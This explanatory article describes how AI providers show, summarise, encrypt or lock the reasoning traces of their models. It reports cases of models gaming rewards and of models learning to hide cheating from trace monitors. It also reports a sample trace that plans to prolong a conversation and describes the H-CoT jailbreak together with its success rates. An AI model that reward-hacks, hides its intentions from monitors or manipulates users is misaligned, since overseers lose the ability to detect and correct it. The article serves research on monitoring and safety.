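# How AI providers expose, summarize, encrypt or open to editing the reasoning of their models

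## What reasoning tokens are and what an API can do with them

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. When asked to find a proof or fix a bug, it first restates the problem, tries an approach, checks it and perhaps switches to another. The tokens (words or pieces of words) that make up this working are called reasoning tokens, and their full text for one request is the reasoning trace, or raw chain of thought. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an early reasoning model, o1-preview, in late 2024. Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (which makes Gemini) and the Chinese company DeepSeek also sell reasoning models today.

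Developers use these models through an application programming interface (API). Their program sends a request to the provider's servers and gets back a response divided into labelled fields. The model generates its reasoning trace on those servers whether or not any field contains it, so the provider has to decide who may read the trace and in what form. The provider also has to decide whether users may write any of the text that the model continues as its own. Providers differ on both questions, and several have changed their policies since 2024.

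### One sequence of tokens

Software converts the labelled fields in a list of messages into a single string of text. It also inserts control tokens, which mark where the user's message begins and ends and where the model's turn starts. *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly published models, says the critical insight about chat models is that all they do is continue a sequence of tokens. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the model's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

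A model generates its reasoning in the same stream of text as its answer. The programmer Ronacher (2026) shows this in *What Is Reasoning* with gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run it, and read and edit everything it generates. gpt-oss generates a marker for an "analysis" channel, then its reasoning, then a marker for a "final" channel, then the answer. An ordinary program called a parser finds the markers and puts the reasoning and the answer into separate fields. The reasoning is the same kind of text as the answer, and the model writes it between the markers because it was trained to.

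Some of the controls are plain text too. Ronacher explains that the effort level in gpt-oss is a short line in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One program for running DeepSeek's model turns reasoning off by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning section, so the model starts directly on the answer.

A model's reasoning can easily be longer than its reply. The sample response in Google's *Gemini thinking*, for a small logic puzzle about three people and three coloured houses, used 62 tokens for input, 297 for reasoning and 171 for the answer. OpenAI says a request may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and advises new users to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and output combined. Users pay the output rate for reasoning tokens, whether or not they can see them. If they set the token limit too low,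 the model can reach it before starting the reply, and they pay for an empty response.

### One request, four kinds of response

Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* uses the example of asking a model for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model generates its reasoning and then replies that the answer is 21. The provider and the settings determine what else the user's program receives.

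| What comes back with the answer | What the user can read | What the user's program returns on the next call, if the trace is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | The whole working text, with any false starts | The same plain text |
| Summary | 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147; 462 = 3 × 147 + 21; 147 = 7 × 21 + 0; so 21 | The encrypted copy that came with the summary |
| Empty field | Nothing beyond the answer | The encrypted copy that came with the empty field |
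| Encrypted block | A long string of meaningless characters | The string, unchanged |

No Claude setting produces the output in the first row, but DeepSeek's API does. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* guide describes a field named `reasoning_content` that carries the chain of thought, next to the `content` field with the answer. In the guide's sample output for a question about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou, the reasoning is mundane. It covers what the user wants, then the need to get the date before looking up the weather.

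Claude users can read at most a summary of the reasoning trace, a shorter text written by a second model. The model that answers never receives this summary. Anthropic charges for the full trace, so the billed token count does not match the text in the response. OpenAI also offers summaries, which can be longer than the answer. In OpenAI's sample, a question about the capital of France gets a six-word answer and a summary of about seventy words. The summary mentions adding a hint of the city's charm, but the answer contains no such hint, and users cannot check what the trace said about it.

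Claude Opus 4.7 and later models return an empty reasoning field by default. Anthropic says the main benefit is that the answer starts to arrive sooner; the price stays the same. Google also returns only the final output unless the user asks for summaries. Anthropic is testing a setting that leaves the reasoning field empty but returns short progress notes while the model works.

The encrypted block usually comes with one of the other items on the list. Claude's responses hold it in a field named `signature`, beside a field that contains the summary or is empty. Gemini attaches one to every step of reasoning, and the summary is optional. A user of either model can therefore have the complete encrypted trace on their own disk but be able to read only a summary of it, or nothing.

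### Why the trace has to come back

A provider that wants to keep its traces private may still send an encrypted copy, because a model retains nothing from one request to the next. Each call starts from whatever text the servers feed in. Losing earlier reasoning matters little in ordinary chat, and DeepSeek's API ignores earlier traces if the model used no tools.

Tools change this. A tool is a function that the user's program runs for the model, such as a database lookup or an edit to a file. The model writes out the call, and generation stops until the user's program sends back the result. One task can take many such rounds.

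Google's *Thought signatures* gives an example with two tools. A user asks for the status of flight AA100 and, if it is delayed, a taxi two hours before departure.

1. The first response holds a call to the flight-checking function and an encrypted block, A. The user's program runs the function and learns that the flight is late and now leaves at noon.
2. The second request contains the original question, the call, block A and the flight status. The response is a call to book a taxi for 10 a.m., with a new block, B.
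3. The third request contains everything so far, A and B included, plus the booking confirmation. Now the model writes its reply.

If the user's program leaves out either block, the Gemini 3 API rejects the request. Anthropic treats such a loop as a single turn that the tool calls interrupt. The trace from before the first call is therefore the start of unfinished reasoning, and without it the model would have the call and its result but not the reasoning that connected them to the task. DeepSeek's traces are unencrypted, but its API also returns an error if a request with tools omits the earlier `reasoning_content`. Secrecy therefore determines only whether the trace is sent in plain text, not whether the program must send it back.

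Coffey and Mital (2025) explain in *Why we built the Responses API* that OpenAI's newer interface keeps a model's reasoning between calls without showing it to the user, whereas the older one, Chat Completions, discards it. They report that GPT-5 scored 5% better on TAUBench, a test of agents that use tools, when its reasoning was kept between calls. That is a modest gain, reported by the company selling the interface, and it isn't evidence for keeping the reasoning on OpenAI's side. The software engineer Goedecke argues in *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API is to help them hide reasoning traces* that users of a model with a readable trace could get the same benefit by pasting the trace into the next request, and that OpenAI needed a new interface only because it would not show the trace. He seems right on the narrow technical point, since DeepSeek's API works this way.

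Between calls, either the provider or the user can store a hidden trace. It is easiest for the provider to store it and give the user an identifier to send with the next request, but some customers cannot let a provider keep their data. The user then has to store the trace, and it must be encrypted if the user may not read it. OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API* (2025) introduced encrypted reasoning items for customers with "Zero Data Retention", an arrangement under which OpenAI stores none of their reasoning. Their programs keep the encrypted block and send it back with the next request, and OpenAI's servers decrypt it for the model. VentureBeat reported that when critics objected that some customers need no data kept after each exchange, Mital replied that they could request the encrypted items and manage the conversation themselves. Google also offers both storage options.

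### Reading and writing

Everything in the table above concerns who can read the trace and in what form. The possible readers include the provider's own staff and monitoring software, the developer who pays for the API, the people who use that developer's product, and outside evaluators, and a provider can treat each of them differently. With an open-weight model, whoever runs it makes these choices. Cerebras, which runs open models for customers, lets them hide the reasoning of GLM-5.3 Flash but not that of Kimi K3.

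A write choice concerns text that the user supplies and the model then treats as its own earlier output. There are three main forms.

Prefill means that the user writes the start of the model's reply. In Hugging Face's example, the user asks for an answer in JSON, a format for structured data, and supplies the opening bracket and the first field name. The model then completes the record. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended the technique for uses such as skipping preambles, enforcing formats and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Claude 4.6 and later models reject prefills.

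Users can also prefill the reasoning trace. In an example from Hugging Face, the user asks the model to explain 1 + 1 and begins its reasoning with a sentence to the effect that this is a simple addition. The reasoning section stays open, so the model continues reasoning from a sentence it didn't generate. Prefilling the reply instead closes that section before generation starts, which prevents the model from adding any more reasoning there.

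The last form is editing earlier turns. When an API stores nothing, the user's program sends the whole conversation with every request and can change it before sending it. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages don't need to have come from Claude. But under the rules in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, users of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can no longer alter the messages, tools or system prompt around a block of reasoning. The same applies to new accounts on four other models, including Opus 5.5. A request that breaks the rule can fail. OpenAI is more lenient. From GPT-6.2 on, if a user inserts or edits content before a reasoning item, the API drops that item and continues.

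An API can grant permission to read reasoning separately from permission to edit it. On Claude, typing new text into an empty reasoning field has no effect, because the server restores the original reasoning from the encrypted copy. A DeepSeek user receives the reasoning as plain text and could edit it before sending it back.

### Four questions about any such choice

A setting that helps one group can hurt another, so it is worth asking the same things of each provider's decision:

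- Does it make jailbreaks easier or harder? A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its training taught it to refuse. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a given jailbreak gets answered.
- Can outsiders check the model, or do they have to take the provider's word for how it behaves?
- Can researchers study how it reasons, which may require them to change the trace as well as read it?
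- Can anyone detect misbehavior, and if so, who?

A provider that hides reasoning traces from every customer may still run a monitor over them. A monitor is a person or program that reads a model's reasoning or actions to catch misbehavior. In that case, only the provider can detect misbehavior in the traces, and it is also the company with the most to lose if any is found.

A reasoning trace is faithful to the extent that it states what actually led to the answer, and a summary is faithful to the extent that it states what is in the trace. Either can fail without the other, so an accurate summary of a misleading trace is still misleading. In a passage that Coffey and Mital reprint, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made his case for monitoring hidden reasoning conditional on the reasoning being "faithful and legible".

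Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehavior from the material it can read. It depends on the monitor's access as much as on the model. The same model can be quite monitorable for its provider, which has the reasoning trace, and hardly monitorable for a customer who receives an empty reasoning field.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains the other's abilities. Traces are attractive training material because they contain the method as well as the result. The trace for the question about 1071 and 462 gives a rival's model a worked example of Euclid's algorithm rather than just the number 21. Both OpenAI and Anthropic cite distillation as a reason for their limits on reusing reasoning in an altered conversation.

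## OpenAI hides o1's raw reasoning

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and announced that it would not show users the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) included o1-preview's reasoning on several difficult problems that the company had picked. ChatGPT users got a model-written summary of the reasoning on their own questions, while API users paid for the reasoning tokens but could not see them.

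OpenAI said it had weighed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". It acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages, and said it was partly making up for them by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in the answer.

OpenAI's explanation for hiding the trace was mostly about monitoring. The company wrote that a hidden trace would let it "read the mind" of the model and perhaps one day look for signs that the model was manipulating the user. That would work only if the model could write its thoughts in unaltered form, so OpenAI could not train the trace to comply with its policies or to please users. But a trace without such training might contain text the company would not want customers to read, and OpenAI said it did not want to make an "unaligned" chain of thought directly visible. Monitoring was still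 an option for the future, and the post included no test of whether the trace was faithful.

OpenAI also reported that it had worked its behavior policies into the model's chain of thought and taught the model to reason about safety rules, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the post. Teaching a model to consult rules as it reasons is different from punishing it for what it writes in its reasoning, but both shape the trace, and OpenAI did not explain how it separated the two. On a set of jailbreaks and difficult edge cases, o1-preview responded safely 93.4% of the time, against 71.4% for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI credited the improvement to the reasoning itself and gave no evidence in the post that hiding the trace made o1 harder to jailbreak.

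OpenAI did not explain in the post what it meant by "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison (2024) took it to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train their models on reasoning it had paid to develop. He was probably right, given OpenAI's later rules against distillation. A later section discusses whether hiding traces stops rivals from copying a model.

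Willison, who builds software on language models, was "not at all happy" with the decision. He wants to know how a model handled his prompt, so he called it a big step backwards to run a complex prompt and have key details of its evaluation hidden. In documentation he quoted that day, OpenAI advised developers who supply background documents to include only the most relevant ones, because too much material could lead o1 to overcomplicate its response. With the reasoning hidden, developers can't check the trace to see which document caused this, so they have to remove documents one at a time and compare the answers.

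### How showing a trace could make it less useful

OpenAI's 2024 argument was that monitoring needs an untrained trace and that an untrained trace is not fit to show. A stronger version adds that showing the trace would itself lead to training on it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, set out most of this reasoning. Their position paper has authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, among others. The argument runs as follows:

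1. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and a reward strengthens whatever led to success. If the reward depends only on the final answer, nothing in the training directly favors a trace that looks good.
2. The trace can therefore contain things that training penalizes in answers, such as a plan to cheat.
3. A monitor that reads the trace can catch the plan, sometimes before the model acts on it.
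4. Once customers can read the trace too, an ugly sentence in it becomes a legal or reputational risk, and the company has a motive to train the model to write cleaner traces.
5. A model can satisfy that training by giving up the plan or by no longer writing it down. A grader that sees only the cleaned-up text would reward both equally.
6. If the model learns to leave the plan out, the misbehavior continues and the monitor misses it.

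The first three points are reasons to read traces. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect incriminating text there. On hard tasks, a model of the usual design has to use its written reasoning as working memory, because a long enough series of steps cannot fit into the computation behind a single token. On easier tasks, it doesn't need to write out its reasoning but often does anyway, and models caught misbehaving have written things like "Let's hack" in their traces. Korbak and colleagues warn that this tendency is less dependable than the need to write on hard tasks, and that even on hard tasks the incriminating part of the reasoning might not appear in the text.

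Later work at OpenAI supports the claim that traces are worth reading. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. According to *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, OpenAI now counts trace monitoring among its layers of defense, along with safety training, behavioral testing and automated code review.

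### Three tests of training on the trace

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested the claim that training can teach a model to leave things out of its trace. They penalized a reasoning model for "bad thoughts", statements in its trace that it intended to cheat. Under enough of this pressure, the model stopped stating the intention but kept cheating. Korbak and colleagues, with Baker as a senior author, cite this work when they warn that training directly on a trace may make it a less faithful account of how the model reached its decision.

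In a smaller experiment, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong the effect can be. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on programming problems, rewarding it for passing the tests it could see and for getting past a monitor that read its trace. They then picked a version of the model that often failed a second, hidden set of tests without disclosing the problem in its reasoning. A monitor that saw only the trace caught 1.4% of the cheating solutions and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the honest ones, so its flags were not useful evidence of cheating. The researchers set out to produce a bad case, so the result shows what can happen under strong pressure but provides little evidence of how often ordinary training does the same.

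Google found the effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning during the run. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google's researchers later went back to the run and measured reward hacking, which means earning the reward through a flaw in the task or its grading instead of doing the work.

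| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who looked only at the model's language would have concluded that the penalty was working. In a comparable run after Google stopped the grader from seeing the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. That comparison makes the case persuasive because it points to the penalty on the trace, rather than reinforcement learning in general, as the cause of the change in language.

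The damage was also partial. If the 26% rise fairly measures the increase in hacks, then every 100 hacks at the start, including 11 silent ones, became 126 by the end, including about 46 silent ones. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, but a monitor could still have found the other 80 or so by reading the model's reasoning. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

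OpenAI also accidentally graded its models' reasoning during training, but reached a more reassuring conclusion. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, by Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI, described the accident in May 2026. In training several recent models, OpenAI had used graders, language models that read a transcript and score it, and some of these could see the reasoning trace. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories, or complete attempts at a task. OpenAI found the problem when it built a system to detect such grading automatically and ran it over past training. It had shared a draft of the paper with Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, which published an independent assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

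To check for harm, OpenAI compared the scores that graders gave with and without the trace and found no easily measured difference. It also tracked a monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the much more important run for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it deliberately rewarded particular properties of traces, such as sounding more confident, and found that various amounts of training did not change those properties. All but one of these experiments applied optimization pressure to more samples than the accident had in any released model.

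Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI, and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too narrow for these measurements to detect. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marked it down only in those. The average scores and the monitorability score would hardly move, but over a long enough run the model could learn to stop mentioning it. The reviewer thought it plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the accident had suppressed statements of this kind. If it had, the trace would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, but OpenAI would have lost early evidence that the model had bad goals.

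The amount of training needed to teach a model such a narrow omission is unknown. Outsiders cannot work it out for OpenAI's models because the company treats the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive. The reviewer pointed out that even a tiny fraction of OpenAI's large training run might exceed the training in almost any published experiment on the question.

The results from Google and OpenAI are compatible. Google penalized the behavior that the model described in its trace, so leaving out the description directly increased the reward. OpenAI's graders had access to the trace, but it apparently had little effect on their scores. The results seem to depend on how strongly the reward is tied to what the trace reveals, and a company that trained its traces to look acceptable to customers would be deliberately making that tie strong.

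### Some training may help

It does not follow that every kind of training on a trace is harmful. Having produced a model that hid its cheating, Anwar and colleagues tried to repair it with a different reward, one for traces that are informative about the output. For each prompt they sampled several traces, each with its output. They then asked how probable each output was given its own trace, compared with its average probability across all the traces sampled for that prompt:

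reward = (1 / length of output) × [log P(output | prompt, own trace) − log (average of P(output | prompt, each sampled trace))]

Suppose a trace describes a plan to special-case the visible tests, and the program then does so. The program is much more likely after that trace than after the others, so the reward is high. A bland trace that could have come before any of the programs earns about zero. Because the reward does not depend on any monitor's verdict, the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. A second term penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow from a given trace, which discourages it from turning ordinary words into a private code.

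After this training, the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating solutions, up from 1.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. When the researchers instead rewarded length until the traces were about as long, the monitor caught 3.9%, so longer traces do not explain the improvement. Without the penalty against private codes, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating solutions but also flagged 20.1% of honest ones.

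They got a similar result when the damage was milder. Training gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly lowered its monitorability on a set of hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48, on a 0-to-4 scale rated by another model. The repair recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the token savings.

This work is early, and a monitor that misses more than 60% of the cheating is a weak safeguard. But the work suggests that monitoring may not require a blanket rule against training on traces. A year earlier, Korbak and colleagues had already thought it plausible, though far from clear, that some ways of supervising a model's reasoning could substantially improve its behavior, and that a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic gain.

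### Whether the argument requires hiding

The experiments show that rewarding a model for clean-looking traces can make those traces useless for monitoring. None of them tested whether letting customers read traces leads a company to give such rewards. A provider could publish every trace and keep all reactions to them out of training. The monitoring argument therefore supports a promise not to reward clean-looking traces, and hiding the traces is only one way to make that promise easier to keep.

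Hiding the raw traces may still be sensible. A company that showed them would have to put up with screenshots of the worst ones, which would tempt it to break its promise not to grade the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues note that training can also put pressure on the reasoning indirectly. If the people who rate a model's answers can see its trace, the trace may influence their ratings, which are then used to train the model. A provider could keep traces away from its paid raters, but it would be harder to prevent this effect in feedback from customers who had just read one.

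OpenAI's summaries are another way to relieve the pressure to make the trace presentable, because the company can polish the summary that customers read and leave the trace unchanged. Customers then depend on the quality of the summary, which is discussed in the section on Google and Anthropic.

Hiding raw reasoning has been poor protection against the training pressure it was supposed to prevent. OpenAI's customers could not read the raw traces of GPT-5.4, but OpenAI's graders still scored some of them. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the same problem at Anthropic, where a technical error exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function in training Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected a much smaller number of training episodes for Opus 4.6. Neither company's problem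 started with a customer complaining about a trace. Automated checks of what graders can see, like the one OpenAI eventually built, address the problem directly, and a company can run them whether or not it publishes traces.

Traces could become less informative even if the promise were kept perfectly. Redwood Research's reviewer listed two other ways this could happen. Developers sometimes train a new model on text from an older one, and the new model may inherit the older one's tendency to leave things out. Training on answers alone can also affect the trace, because the same model writes both. The reviewer thought either of these could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI, and thought it a mistake for activists or company staff to focus too much on preventing training on traces.

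A model might also shape its trace in response to information that someone is reading it, even without being trained to do so. If models could do this easily, publishing traces would carry a risk even if providers kept every promise about training. OpenAI's finding that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought is therefore good news for openness as well as for monitoring. But there are exceptions. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a benchmark of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark did not exist yet.

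The drawback of hiding traces is that outsiders depend on the company to find problems and decide to publish them. If traces were public and began to sound sanitized, users and researchers would have a chance of noticing. OpenAI did publish, and it added answers to the most important questions that Redwood Research raised about the draft. But the reviewer also wrote that the post would not convince a reader who assumed the company was selecting its evidence. Such a reader has little reason to trust a promise not to train on the traces, because hiding them removes one of the few ways to check it.

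Korbak and colleagues noted that visible traces would let users observe and report issues but would also add pressure to make traces look safe, and they made no recommendation on whether to show them. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in the reports that accompany new models, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability falls during training, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. A developer can do all of this while keeping traces hidden, and outsiders could examine the published results, though they would be relying on the developer's own measurements.

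On this evidence, OpenAI has a good reason not to train its traces to look acceptable, but a much weaker reason to hide them. Hiding them most directly serves its competitive advantage.

### The rules in late 2026

OpenAI has continued to hide its models' raw reasoning since o1, except in the open-weight gpt-oss models, but developers have become more dependent on the opaque reasoning items in its API. According to OpenAI's developer guide, older models by default ignored the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, whereas the GPT-5.6 models use it if it is available. A developer debugging a long conversation may therefore have to account for the influence of many earlier traces they could never read.

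The first developers to use o1-preview through the API did not get summaries of its reasoning. The API now provides summaries, but only if the developer requests them, and whether a concise or a detailed version is available depends on the model. To get summaries from the latest models, developers may first have to verify their organization, which OpenAI says is "to ensure safe deployment".

The verification rule dates from April 2025. Singh (2025), in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*, reported that an organization would need a government-issued ID, and that OpenAI presented the process as a way to reduce unsafe use of its models. When o3 and o4-mini came out that month, a developer wrote in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement* that unverified accounts in the three lower usage tiers could not use the models, and that those in the top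 two tiers could use them but without streamed reasoning summaries. According to OpenAI's help page, some models and features require a separate review or approval in addition to verification.

Some customers must identify themselves to read even a summary, which is the version of the reasoning that OpenAI considers fit for customers. This is strange for a policy that OpenAI publicly defended mainly as a way to preserve monitoring. Concern about misuse or copying could explain the rule. OpenAI is more explicit about why it restricts reuse of the opaque items. The API discards earlier reasoning if the developer switches to a different family of models, a less capable model or another organization's account, and OpenAI calls this one of its safeguards against distillation. Since GPT-6.2, the API also discards an item if the identifier for the end user has changed.

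OpenAI has also acted against users who tried to prompt the model into revealing its raw trace. Within days of o1-preview's release, Ars Technica reported that the company was emailing them warnings and threatening to cut off their access.

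## DeepSeek-R1 and other models that show their full reasoning

Four months after OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that showed its full reasoning. DeepSeek (2025) announced DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January and rated its performance "on par with OpenAI-o1". Anyone could download the model's parameters under the MIT License, which allows commercial use and modification with very few conditions. The API returned the full trace with each answer, and DeepSeek told developers in its API guide that they could "view, display, and distill" it.

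DeepSeek allowed others to distill R1, which OpenAI had apparently wanted to prevent with its own models when it cited competitive advantage. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into six smaller models and published them. In the release notice, it presented all this as support for open-source AI. It did not discuss monitoring or jailbreaks there, or answer OpenAI's argument that showing a reasoning trace creates pressure to clean it up.

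R1's API let users read the trace but returned an error if the next request included it, so developers had to delete the trace between calls. This did little harm, because the API did not support tools for R1.

The rule is now almost the reverse. According to the late-2026 version of DeepSeek's guide *思考模式* ("Thinking Mode"), the API rejects any request that includes tools but omits earlier reasoning traces, even if the model used none of the tools. The guide doesn't describe any check for whether the returned traces have been altered.

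### Who still shows full traces in late 2026

Several other providers show their models' reasoning. *Reasoning*, a guide from the French company Mistral, describes a "thinking" chunk that contains the trace and arrives before the answer. Mistral Large 4 always returns one, since users can reduce its reasoning but can't turn it off. The Chinese company Moonshot also returns reasoning as text for Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, although Kimi's *use thinking models* says only that the field "may be returned". Both companies tell developers to send the reasoning back in later turns, and Mistral warns that removing it makes the output much worse.

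Alibaba shows the reasoning of models whose parameters it does not release. At the end of 2025, Alibaba Cloud's *Deep thinking* listed the closed model qwen3-max-preview among those that return their thinking process in a readable field. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Alibaba has kept the parameters of its top models closed since late 2025. Alibaba's newer flagship, Qwen4-Max, appears in sample code in Alibaba Cloud's *Image and video understanding*. Because its predecessor returned its full trace, Qwen4-Max probably does too.

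According to SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*, Grok 4.7 gives users summaries and an encrypted block instead of its full reasoning. The summaries from SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, can be detailed. In the sample, about a projectile launched from a cliff, the summary uses conservation of energy to work out the speed on impact and explains why the launch angle doesn't affect it. A reader gets the whole method but can't tell whether the model tried something else first.

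| Model | Reasoning the developer can read | How earlier reasoning returns to the model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Full trace | As plain text, if the request offers tools |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Trace, which "may be returned" | As plain text, unchanged |
| Mistral Large 4 | Full trace | As plain text |
| qwen3-max-preview (closed) | Full trace, as of December 2025 | Not covered in the 2025 guide's basic examples |
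| gpt-oss | Full trace | Whoever runs the model decides |
| Grok 4.7 | Summary | As an encrypted block |

OpenAI's gpt-oss also shows its full reasoning, even though the company hides the reasoning of the models it sells through its own API. In a sample response from gpt-oss-120b published by Google Cloud, the reasoning includes the sentence "There's no request for disallowed content" before the model introduces itself. OpenAI advises developers not to show this reasoning to end users. That fits its 2024 argument that reasoning left unaltered for monitoring may be unsuitable for customers to read. But OpenAI can't enforce the advice, because it doesn't control how other people run the model.

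### What people can learn from a full trace

Even a trivial trace can contain something the answer leaves out. In one of Alibaba's samples, the user asks the model who it is, and the model replies with a friendly introduction that ends with an offer of help. In the trace, the model plans to "subtly plant seeds in my answer to encourage further questions". If the trace is faithful, the model was also trying to prolong the conversation, and a user who saw only the reply would have had no particular reason to suspect it.

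*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) used readable traces to study models that became less safe after further training on only mathematics or programming. The researchers gave the models 313 harmful requests, counted the unsafe answers, and then counted how many of those had traces with at least one sentence in which the model argued itself out of refusing. If the reasoning field had been empty, they could have measured the increase in unsafe answers but would have had no sign of how the models came to give them. The count doesn't prove that these sentences caused the unsafe answers, since a model could write one after it was already set to comply.

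Other work requires more than reading. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, investigated whether long reasoning weakens refusals. They started with s1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, and 100 harmful requests. The model complied with 27% when the researchers cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned as usual and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer. That could have several explanations, so they looked inside another open-weight model, Qwen3-14B:

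1. They compared the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, on harmful and harmless instructions. The difference between the two averages gave them a "refusal direction", which they scaled to a vector *v* of length one.
2. They checked that this direction affects behavior. Removing it from the activations raised compliance with harmful instructions from 11% to 91%. Adding it on harmless instructions cut compliance from 94% to 1%.
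3. For any prompt, they could then measure the strength of the refusal signal as R = ⟨*h*, *v*⟩, where *h* is the activation at the last input token. R is large when the activation points strongly in the refusal direction.
4. They placed between about 1,000 and 47,000 tokens of harmless puzzle reasoning in the model's context. As the reasoning got longer, R fell for harmful requests but hardly changed for harmless ones.

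Zhao and colleagues call this "refusal dilution". The activations at each token depend on a weighted mix of everything before it, and a harmful request makes up less of that mix when thousands of tokens about a puzzle surround it. Their measurements supported this explanation, since the model's attention to the harmful words fell relative to its attention to the puzzle. Disabling the attention components that showed this pattern most clearly also weakened the refusal signal more than disabling the same number of components chosen at random.

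They had to control the reasoning and measure what happened inside the model, which an API that only displayed the trace would not have allowed. Anwar and colleagues also needed the model's parameters, because they retrained gpt-oss-120b to make its traces easier to monitor. For this kind of research, DeepSeek's release of the parameters matters more than its choice to show traces in its API. However, the models whose parameters researchers can access are often smaller than those most people use. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b, but could not run the internal measurements on Claude or Gemini.

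### Harmful and private text in the trace

A trace can also contain text that is unsafe to show customers. Zhao and colleagues, citing a safety assessment of R1 by Zhou and colleagues, *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), write that harmful text becomes more likely as reasoning models get stronger, and that much of it appears in the trace. One would expect this if developers train answers to be safe and mostly leave traces alone. A model might work through part of a dangerous procedure before refusing, and anyone reading the trace would still have that part.

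A provider that shows traces therefore has to screen both the traces and the answers before displaying them. *H-CoT* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that in early 2025 DeepSeek's chat service often displayed a harmful response and then replaced it with an apology, so a user could copy both the response and the reasoning before they disappeared. Providers can prevent this by holding text back until a filter has checked it, but this slows the display.

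Displayed reasoning can also reveal private information. Suppose a travel company gives its booking assistant a passenger's medical notes and tells it not to mention them. The assistant might discuss the notes in its reasoning while deciding which seat to suggest, then leave them out of the reply. If the company's app displays the trace, whoever is making the booking can read that discussion. Confidential instructions could leak too. In another of Alibaba's samples, the trace mentions guidelines about keeping a "human-like persona", but the reply doesn't mention them.

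Whether showing a trace does harm depends on who reads it. In the travel example, the developer supplied the notes and learns nothing new from seeing them in a trace, so the harm comes from passing the trace on to someone else. OpenAI's advice about gpt-oss handles this quite well because it lets developers read the reasoning for debugging but not show it to their customers. This is a much narrower restriction than hiding the trace from everyone, but it doesn't help when the developer is the one seeking harmful material.

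### H-CoT and the fall in refusals

The best-known argument that displaying reasoning is dangerous comes from a jailbreak called H-CoT. It adds text to a request that imitates the model's own reasoning as it carries out a task. Kuo and colleagues based this text on reasoning that the models displayed. A model that checks requests by reasoning about them can then carry on with the task as if it had already finished the check. The researchers wrote 50 extremely harmful requests, presented as teaching material, on topics from fraud to terrorism, and tried each one five or ten times on each model.

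| Model | Reasoning on display | Attack success without H-CoT | Attack success with H-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Summary in ChatGPT | 0.8% | 94.6% |
| OpenAI o1-pro | Summary in ChatGPT | 1.2% | 97.6% |
| OpenAI o3-mini, through the API | None | 8.4% | 98.0% |
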